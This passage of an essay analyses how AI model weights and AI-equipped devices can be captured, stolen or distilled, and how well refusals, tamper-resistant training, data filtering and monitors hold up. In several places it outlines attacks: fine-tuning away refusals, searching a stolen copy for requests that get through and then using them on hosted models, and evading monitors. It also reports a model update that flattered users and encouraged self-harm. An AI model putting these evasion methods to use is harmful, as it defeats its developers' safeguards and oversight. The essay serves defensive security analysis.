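The capture of an intact drone that is switched off may be nearly as bad for its owner as the capture of one that is running. If the drone can start without a password or a signal from its operators, it will pass its start-up checks and decrypt its weights for anyone who connects a battery. The captor can repeat this as often as the attack requires. Being switched off protects the weights only if restarting the drone requires something the captor does not have, or if the drone has erased its key.

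The worst case is a device captured intact and still running, because it has already passed the start-up checks, used its key and loaded readable weights, which the captor could not do. If starting it required a secret from its operators, the captor no longer needs that secret as long as the power stays on. A captured server may also still have open connections to other machines.

The captor can learn a lot from such a device without extracting any weights. Someone who wants to hide fuel tanks from a drone can put pictures in front of its camera, record what it recognises and keep changing the disguise until it no longer recognises the tanks. Memory encryption and verified start-up don't prevent this, because the device is working as designed.

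## Models that never leave the data centre

The F-117 had to fly over Yugoslavia to bomb it, so every mission could leave a wreck in Serbia. The most capable AI models usually run in guarded buildings far from any enemy and answer questions over a network. An enemy who captures a user's laptop gets any conversations stored on it and perhaps a login that works until the owner cancels it, but not the weights, which are on the server.

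Developers keep these models in the data centre partly because of their size, since a trillion-parameter model needs more than a dozen data-centre processors to run. The reason is also commercial, since a company that sells a model's answers does not want its customers to own the file that produces them.

### Claude and the Maven system

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It puts data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map, where image-recognition models mark possible targets and users can order a strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Until then, Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, had supplied Maven's language functions, such as answering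 questions about documents. The public does not know what part Claude played in any particular strike.

Claude ran on servers in a classified cloud. Maven operates on classified networks, and its developer, the software company Palantir, brought Claude to those networks in November 2024. According to the announcement on Business Wire, Palantir hosts Claude in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, supported by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Scientific American describes the platform's security level as up to "secret". Neither source identifies the building that houses the servers, but an Iranian engineer who took apart a downed American drone would have had no reason to expect any part of Claude inside.

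The weights had still left Anthropic's control. In 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic took the dispute to court. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court it had no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and no "kill switch". LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) adds that an update would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying it could not interfere, but one would also expect a classified network to work this way. If someone stole the weights from that network, Anthropic might not find out unless the government told it.

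### How weights can leave a guarded building

An intruder who reaches the weights over a network still has to get them out. Sending a file takes

$$\text{time in seconds} = \frac{8 \times \text{size in bytes}}{\text{bits per second}}$$

Transferring a 1 TB file takes a little over two hours at a billion bits per second, and about nine days at ten million. A developer can therefore slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Ordinary answers still fit under such a limit, because 1 TB is enough for roughly 170 million answers of a thousand words each.

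In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and stole the weights of its image model, which were soon circulating online. Documented thefts of a leading language model from its developer's own servers are much harder to find. There may have been none, or the victims may not have noticed or may have chosen to keep quiet.

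Hackers can also steal what examiners would otherwise look for in wreckage, without needing any captured hardware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a group that the company links to Russian state espionage stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers spent several days taking it apart and learned the product's architecture, parts and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. Ukraine gets a similar list of parts from downed Russian drones.

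Insiders can take weights or know-how without breaking in. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. The best-known insider case involved know-how rather than weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Know-how is also harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on.

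Some of the best-known leaks came from people who had permission to hold the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the files for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but too many people already had copies, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had released a compressed version of an older model. Both companies had already given the files to outsiders, so these cases are better evidence of how quickly a leak becomes irreversible than of how easily a laboratory's own defences fail.

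Installing a model on a customer's premises adds another party that holds a copy of its weights. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on servers in the customer's building, even without an internet connection, which suits ministries and banks that cannot let data out. This keeps the customer's secrets from Google, but Google must rely on hardware protections and the customer's guards to keep its weights secret.

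The host government, or whoever overthrows or invades it, could also seize a server abroad. As with any captured device, soldiers who seize the building have a much better chance of extracting the weights if the machines are still running, because they can then try the known attacks on confidential computing. No seizure of a data centre for its weights has become public. Developers could still limit the damage by sending only older or smaller models to risky places.

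Stealing hardware alone does not give a thief a model. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, describes organised criminals who target AI equipment in freight, a $150 million problem, according to Fortune's headline. New processors on their way to a data centre have no weights on them.

### RAND's five security levels

The scale people usually use to discuss how well a laboratory protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to a summary with the same title from Irregular, a security company that one of them runs. Each security level (SL) corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system should be able to stop.

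| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
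| SL5 | The same agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from the first security level to the last, while the claimed protection becomes less certain. A system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attacker. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the fifth level into requirements for data centres, says in its abstract that a system at that level "could plausibly" do so. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was not yet achievable, and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. For the lower levels, they advised keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hardening the software through which everyone else uses the model.

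It is hard to find out which level any laboratory has reached. The speaker at FAR.AI said this was "not publicly stated anywhere" before offering a personal estimate. Laboratories have mostly published goals. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter security for its newest model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, but said the standard did not cover state attackers or sophisticated insiders. That would be roughly SL3 without its hardest part. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but this does not mean that Google meets them.

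The American government has also mainly described what it wants. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new standards for high-security data centres that could resist the most capable states. An essay that shares authors with the RAND report, published by the think tank IFP, proposed a national sprint to reach SL5. Its writers probably did not think the leading companies were close to that level.

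The scale may also be going out of date. Nevo and colleagues measured attackers by their staff and budget, based on what those could achieve in 2024, and AI has since made hackers far more productive. Anthropic describes a lone activist, some criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled operators. If one person with good AI tools can now do the work of ten, defences that stopped an SL2 attacker in 2024 may now face an SL3 attack from the same person. Defenders have AI tools too, so the net effect is unclear.

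### What the answers give away

A competitor without access to a model's weights can still learn from the model by training another one on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher answers a question *x* with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. The usual method adjusts the student's weights to reduce

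$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *q* is the probability that the student assigned to the token the teacher actually wrote. *L* is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in the formula, so the student can have a completely different structure.

The formula also explains why distillers want the teacher's reasoning. The final answer to a maths problem gives the student only one or two tokens to learn from, while the teacher's written working gives it hundreds, including the steps that led to the answer. Anthropic now has Claude show a summary of its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

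A model's answers can also reveal a little about its weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's public interface, for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. The method does not recover the earlier layers, which hold most of a large model's weights.

### The accusations of 2026

The dispute over distillation by Chinese companies grew through the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported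 the story.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By its September report, the company had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. It gave counts for five of them, leaving out MiniMax and SenseTime:

| Laboratory | Exchanges (more than) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
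|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are a poor basis for ranking because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, yet its daily rate was more than three times as high. The counts also include exchanges that served other purposes. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, returned its answers as their own and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

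If that is right, secrets also leaked to Anthropic from users who thought they were dealing with a Chinese model. Anthropic says the forwarded questions included footage records from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, submitted by someone it believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database.

In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory that named six companies, including StepFun, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

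China's Commerce Ministry rejected the agencies' claims as groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry has a point about the technique, which Anthropic agrees is legitimate in itself. But the ministry's general defence of distillation does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about fake accounts, stolen payment details and breaches of its terms.

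The sharpest argument was over Kimi K3, a very large model that Moonshot released in mid-July. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot deserved a Guinness record if it had researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, credited K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*).

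Xia's dates are strong evidence that K3 is not simply a copy of Fable. They don't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers, or months of earlier training on other Claude models. Anthropic's September report gives the Fable claim little support, because it says only one distillation case involved a model of Fable's class, and its account of Moonshot is mostly about Opus, a less powerful Claude model.

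Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence, using network addresses, payment patterns and data that matched particular employees, but it has not released the logs. It competes with the accused companies and has long argued for restricting their access to chips. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence. The agencies' advisory also contains an obvious error. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error makes the advisory's other details harder to trust.

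Large-scale distillation probably took place, since several companies and agencies describe the same practice and the accused have mostly disputed its importance or its legality. Outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed to the finished models, because those models have too many possible sources to separate. The same problem arises in judging how much the F-117's coating contributed to the J-20.

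### A distilled model and a stolen one

Someone who steals weights has the original model and can run it the same day, while a distiller has only text with which to train another model. At a thousand words an answer, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to nearly a terabyte, about the size of a trillion-parameter weights file, but would contain no weights. To use the text, a distiller needs a good model of its own, the chips to train it and people with the skills to do so. Distillation therefore helps a laboratory that is already close behind far more than it helps a criminal group, which could run stolen weights but could not build a model good enough to make distillation useful.

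The student will also be weaker than its teacher on subjects the questions did not cover, although Anthropic's own experiments suggest that improvements in reasoning carry over to subjects the exchanges barely touched.

A distiller has an advantage over a thief because it can switch to newer models, while the thief has only the version it stole. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

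Owners can also act against distillers. Anthropic bans accounts, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity and blocks requests that look like distillation. The three American agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the student learns less. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer pays for worse answers. Such measures can protect a model, though the distiller may turn to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable after the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker.

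## What capture does to safety measures

Anthropic could frustrate Zhipu because every question and answer passed through Anthropic's servers. Someone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model without sending the developer anything. The effect of capture on a safety measure then depends mainly on whether the developer put it in the programs around the model, in the weights, or in the choice of training text.

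### Measures outside the weights

A thief who copies only the weights leaves behind the filters, monitoring and account rules. A captor who seizes a whole server may also get the filter programs, but can switch them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external safeguards trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that account rules do not help either, because they control access that the holder already has.

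Casper and colleagues were writing about models whose developers publish the weights. Nobody can recall published or stolen copies. But a developer that intends to publish can check in advance how the model behaves without filters, while one that expects to keep the weights private may have relied partly on filters for safety. A leaked model could therefore be more dangerous than a published one of equal ability.

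The measures that restrain a drone are mostly ordinary software, such as a limit on where it may fly, a list of objects it must not attack, or a rule that an operator has to approve each strike. The drone's recognition model has no refusals to remove, but a captor who can read the software and run the drone can probably rewrite the software.

### Refusals

A language model's refusal behavior is stored in its weights, so a newly stolen model still refuses the requests it refused before. But whoever holds the weights can train the model further, and programs that check questions and answers cannot prevent that, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out.

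Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, it measured what such a holder could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a skilled adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. After further training, the model refused almost nothing and kept its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, but overall it still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. That comparison helped OpenAI decide to publish. It does not provide reassurance about the much stronger models of 2026, but any owner who fears capture can run the same test and judge a model by what it can do without its refusals.

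Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build safeguards that would survive in hostile hands. Their method, TAR, rehearses attacks during training. In each of 750 rounds, simulated adversaries train copies of the model for 64 steps, a step being one small adjustment of the weights. TAR then changes the original weights so that the same attacks would achieve less. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

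$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is an average over the simulated attacks, and it is small when the attacked copies still do badly on the dangerous subject. The second is small when the original model still does well on everything else. The two λs set how much each term counts.

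Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a model with 8 billion parameters, using harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. Guessing scores 25 percent, and the undefended model scored 70.5 percent. After 26 different attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2 percent, while models with four other defences recovered to between 61 and 66 percent. Averaged across three dangerous subjects, TAR reduced accuracy on unrelated questions by 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model.

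Later tests were harsher. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including a TAR model and four others with special defences, and none kept its refusals under every test. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training examples or more, while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred training steps. The outside testers' figure is the better guide to what a defence would withstand from a captor, because a captor, like them, has no stake in the defence succeeding.

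Some developers use unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model instead of teaching the model to withhold it. This is difficult when the unwanted knowledge and harmless skills share the same weights. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that strong edits damaged neighbouring abilities, while gentle edits left the dangerous answers obtainable.

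### Knowledge the model never learned

No wording can get a model to reveal a fact it never learned, so a captor who wants that fact has to supply it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much a captor would have to supply. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. They used two filters. In the main phase of training, the stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which removed about 8 percent of the documents. In the final phase, the gentler filter passed such documents to a small text classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Running this classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

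The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but knew far less of the unwanted biology. They still showed substantial resistance when the researchers trained them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. This resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it soon undid the safeguards added to the other models.

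A captor could run much larger attacks. The 305 million tokens were only 0.055 percent of the original training text, and each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing power. Their attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, which its creators had spent over $200,000 producing along with the accompanying test questions.

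Filtering therefore makes the knowledge harder to obtain, but how much this matters depends on who has the copy. It would hardly hinder a state with its own biologists. It matters more if the state's copy leaks to people who have no experts and no collection of specialist papers. Filtering would do little to protect a drone's recognition model, because pictures are easy to get. An army that captures a model never trained to recognize a certain vehicle can photograph the vehicle and train the model on the pictures.

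Filtering individual tokens out of training data seems to work better than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed tokens because a harmless page can contain a dangerous sentence. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, too small to learn anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in. After token filtering, that model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Restoring medical knowledge to the token-filtered model took 13 times as much text as restoring it to a model that had undergone unlearning.

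Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model. They suggest that the filtered model can refuse without having to recognise that a question is dangerous, because it only has to notice that the subject is unfamiliar.

The newest method goes beyond leaving text out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medical documents, but used some of them to push the model away from the subject while it was still learning everything else. An ordinary training step lowers the model's error on the text it is reading. In simplified form,

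$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

where *L* is the error, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is the size of the step. After every 50 such steps, the method takes one in the opposite direction on medical text:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

The multiplier *c* was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The researchers then measured how much medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

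| Parameters (millions) | Filtering only (tokens) | Filtering, then unlearning (tokens) | Filtering with suppression during training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the captor's work by about 20, and this advantage grew with model size. Both results are encouraging, but 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of that model's training data, and a captor could collect that many in an afternoon. By the end of the experiment, the suppressed model had also lost its lead on medical test questions over a model trained with token filtering.

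These counts look far worse than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical papers as well as a small unfiltered model trained mainly on educational web pages. Much of that improvement can probably come from learning the papers' style. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialist questions, which require knowing the facts.

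The main evidence against filtering comes from OpenAI, which roughly halved several sets of biology data before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. But halving is weak filtering, because a fact that appears in a thousand documents still appears in about five hundred. The result is compatible with the academic studies, which tried to remove nearly everything. Those studies used small models, however, and it remains uncertain whether near-complete removal would work as well in a leading model.

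Filtering also has limits that better filters won't remove. It can keep facts out of a model, but apparently can't prevent tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these tendencies don't depend on any particular fact, and point to earlier studies in which removing abusive text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Their filtered models could also use biology they had never learned if someone included the relevant passage in the prompt. Adding a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination the researchers tried withstood every test.

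For models that stay in a data centre, one proposal is to train the model without the sensitive material and keep that material in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. A thief who took only the weights would get a model that lacks the material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explores another approach, which trains a model so that risky knowledge collects in a dedicated set of parameters. In principle, the developer could then leave those parameters out of any copy installed somewhere exposed. Neither approach helps when a device needs the knowledge and has no link to its owner.

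### Kerckhoffs's principle

Russian officials said they used the F-117's remains to improve air defences against aircraft that were still flying. A captured model can likewise help an adversary counter the systems still in service, because those systems usually have the same weights.

Cryptographers have long planned for this kind of loss. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published requirements for army ciphers in a French military journal, the best known of which is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalled hearing from a former National Security Agency (NSA) official that the agency routinely assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

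An army can't redesign its cipher machine every time it loses one, but it can issue a new key overnight. Weights make a poor secret because a weights file is usually identical across a fleet and may take weeks or months to retrain, while a key can be different in every device and takes moments to replace. A designer who followed Kerckhoffs would assume that the enemy had the weights and would rely on something else, such as keys held in each device's hardware.

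The principle is harder to follow with neural networks than with ciphers. Cryptographers know how to build a cipher that stays secure against an enemy who has studied every detail of it, but judging by the record of tamper-resistant refusals, nobody yet knows how to do the same for a model's refusals. A disguise that works on one drone will also normally work on every other drone with the same weights.

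### The chance of losing at least one

The NSA's assumption sounds gloomy, but simple arithmetic supports it. If each of *n* devices has a probability *p* of capture in a year, and the captures are independent, the chance that the enemy gets at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For 100 identical devices with a 1 percent chance each,

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

so the owner has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one within a year. Over two years the figure rises to 87 percent, and with 1,000 devices a loss in the first year is almost certain. To keep the yearly risk for the 100 devices below 5 percent, the owner would have to cut the risk for each one to about 1 in 2,000.

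Real captures are not independent, because devices travel in convoys and sit in depots, and an enemy who overruns a depot gets many at once. For the same average losses, clustering makes a year without losses more likely. In the extreme case, where the enemy captures either all 100 devices or none, the chance of losing at least one is only 1 percent. Attack drones are at the other extreme, because their owner sends all of them into enemy territory and can only hope that few come down in readable condition.

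Splitting the fleet among different models limits the damage from a capture. Suppose the owner divides 100 devices into ten groups of ten and gives each group its own model. The chance of losing at least one device is still 63 percent, but each model has less than a 10 percent chance of capture, and a single capture exposes nine other devices instead of 99. However, the owner has to train and maintain ten models, and they may share many of the same mistakes if they all learned from the same pictures.

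### When secrecy helps

People disagree about whether secrecy is a poor defence. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the message announcing his article, the American law professor Peter Swire contrasted the computer experts' cliché that "there is no security through obscurity" with the military one that "loose lips sink ships". The article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), tries to explain the disagreement by setting out the conditions under which each is right.

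According to the summary in Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, secrecy helps little when an attacker can probe a system easily, because the attacker soon finds out what the owner was hiding. Secrecy makes more sense when probing is difficult, impossible or pointless. One factor in Swire's model is how much an attacker learns from each attack. The model ranks such factors only as high or low, so Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls it "semi-mathematical".

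Capture lets an adversary study a system at length and without interference. Before the F-117 came down, a Serbian radar crew could study it only for seconds at a time, and each attempt risked drawing a missile. Afterward, an engineer could examine a recovered panel for as long as necessary. Similarly, anyone testing a hosted AI model must use an account that the developer can monitor and close, but someone with a copy can run as many tests as they like unobserved. Secrecy about the model therefore loses most of its value once an adversary has a copy, but the effect on each safety measure depends on whether the copy includes that measure.

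Capture weakens refusals more than any other safety measure. The stolen model refuses the same requests as the original, so the captor can search in private for a request that gets through, then use it once on the hosted version. Even a slightly damaged copy may be good enough for this, as the chilled-memory experiment by Won and colleagues showed for image recognition.

A filter on the developer's server stays more secret, because the weights reveal little about it. A captor who has found a promising request in private still has to test whether the filter catches it, and may lose an account with each attempt. This holds only if the captor did not steal the filter too, which is a good reason to store the filter and the weights on different machines.

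Secrecy is most useful for monitors. Shostack + Friends Blog describes surveillance as a case where, on Swire's account, secrecy helps the defender a great deal. People who don't know what a monitor looks for can't easily avoid it, and if it only keeps a record, they learn nothing from being noticed. A developer who bans an account immediately stops that user but also reveals that something in the last few messages triggered the ban. Secrecy doesn't protect a monitor on board a captured device, because the captor can read what it was built to report.

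Developers often give a model hidden instructions, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. These are not part of the weights, so a thief who copies only the weights doesn't get them. But a field device has to carry its instructions, and if it stores them as plain text, anyone who captures it may be able to read the owner's rules. If a drone has orders to break off attacks near hospitals, for example, an enemy who learns this could park vehicles there to protect them. The owner cannot sensibly drop such a rule, so it should plan on the enemy knowing it. Passwords and similar secrets should be kept out of the instructions, because anyone who reads the text could use them.

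Keeping a model secret also prevents outside researchers from finding and reporting its weaknesses. This is a bigger problem after a capture, because the enemy can then study the model while those researchers still can't. Once the owner knows that an enemy has a copy, it has less reason to keep friendly testers away. It may still not want to publish the model, because other enemies may not have it yet, but it could give a trusted group the same access as the captor. Princeton CITP draws a similar lesson from Kerckhoffs, that designers can't avoid secrecy altogether but should be careful about which kind they rely on.

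### How much time secrecy can buy

A secret does not have to last for ever to be useful. Suppose the owner replaces its model every *R* days, and the captor gets each new version as soon as it enters service but needs *S* days to extract it and find a weakness. The captor can then use the weakness for

$$R - S$$

days, or not at all if *S* is larger than *R*. With a new model every 90 days and a captor who needs 60, the weakness works for 30 days out of 90. If encryption or some other obstacle adds another month to the captor's work, the weakness is out of date by the time the captor finds it. An obstacle that would be worthless against a patient enemy can therefore be enough when the owner replaces the model quickly.

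Software owners can respond much faster than the Air Force, which flew the F-117 for nine more years without ordering any changes in response to the loss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version, according to Casper and colleagues. It could do that for every user at once, but it can't do the same for gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

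The same episode shows the risk of hurried changes, because the update had caused the problem. An owner that rushes out new weights after a capture may introduce faults that its own side discovers in combat. Reverting to an older version is quicker but doesn't help if the enemy has already studied that version. New weights may also keep the old weakness, particularly if the owner trained them on the same data, so the owner has to work out which weaknesses the captor could have found and test the new weights for them.

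Changing a system quickly is also much easier in a data centre than in the field. The drones over Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, so their makers could change only those that had not yet taken off. Devices in remote depots may have to wait for a technician with a cable. The owner also needs to know that it has lost something. An army usually notices a missing drone, even if it can't tell whether the enemy found it intact, but a company may never learn that someone copied its weights, and would then have no reason to act quickly.

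## Destroying or locking a lost system, and what investigators lose by it

An owner that cannot replace its weights quickly can still try to stop a captor from getting anything useful out of the lost machine. The US Air Force has tried this with secret aircraft for decades and found it hard even on its own territory.

### Recovering or bombing a wreck

When an F-117 crashed in California on 11 July 1986, the Air Force controlled the site for almost four weeks. Armed guards kept even firefighters out, and low-flying aircraft had to stay about six miles away. The recovery team sifted the soil and set off explosive charges on the hillside to free buried pieces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a television crew still found three bags of fragments within 150 feet of a landing pad the Air Force had built for its helicopters.

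An owner also has to find the wreck. In October 1987 another F-117 crashed inside the Air Force's own range in Nevada, and searchers did not find it until the following afternoon. A pilot had seen a flash in the area and an American satellite had detected a hot spot, but the search team had neither report.

In April 1989 an SR-71 spy plane crashed into the sea off the Philippines. A Navy salvage ship raised the engines and many of the sensors, then the main structure 17 days after the crash. The ship carried Navy SEALs because communist guerrillas controlled part of the nearby coast. The United States had acknowledged the plane 25 years earlier, but it still did not want the sensors and defensive equipment to reach Moscow or Beijing.

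The F-117 lost in 1999 came down in hostile territory, where the Air Force could not recover it and did not bomb it. Richelson wrote in July 2001 that the Air Force had made no attempt to bomb the wreck, and reported the Pentagon's argument that 1970s stealth technology no longer needed protecting. A footnote in Lambeth's study, which appeared later that year, cites comments from Air Force headquarters that F-15E fighter-bombers immediately went on alert to destroy the wreck with guided weapons. By the time the Air Force had located the wreck, however, CNN was there and a strike would have endangered bystanders.

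These accounts are consistent if the Air Force prepared a strike and never launched it, but they suggest different motives. An air force has little reason to ready aircraft to destroy a wreck it considers worthless, so the argument that the technology was old was probably partly an attempt to make the best of a missed chance. The alert may also have been routine. General John Loh, a former head of Tactical Air Command, told reporters that destroying such wreckage was "the standing procedure". The headquarters staff who supplied the footnote had an interest in showing that the Air Force had tried to follow that procedure.

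An air force that wants to bomb a wreck needs to know its exact position, decide quickly and have a site clear of people. Building a self-destruct mechanism into the machine removes all three requirements.

### American anti-tamper policy

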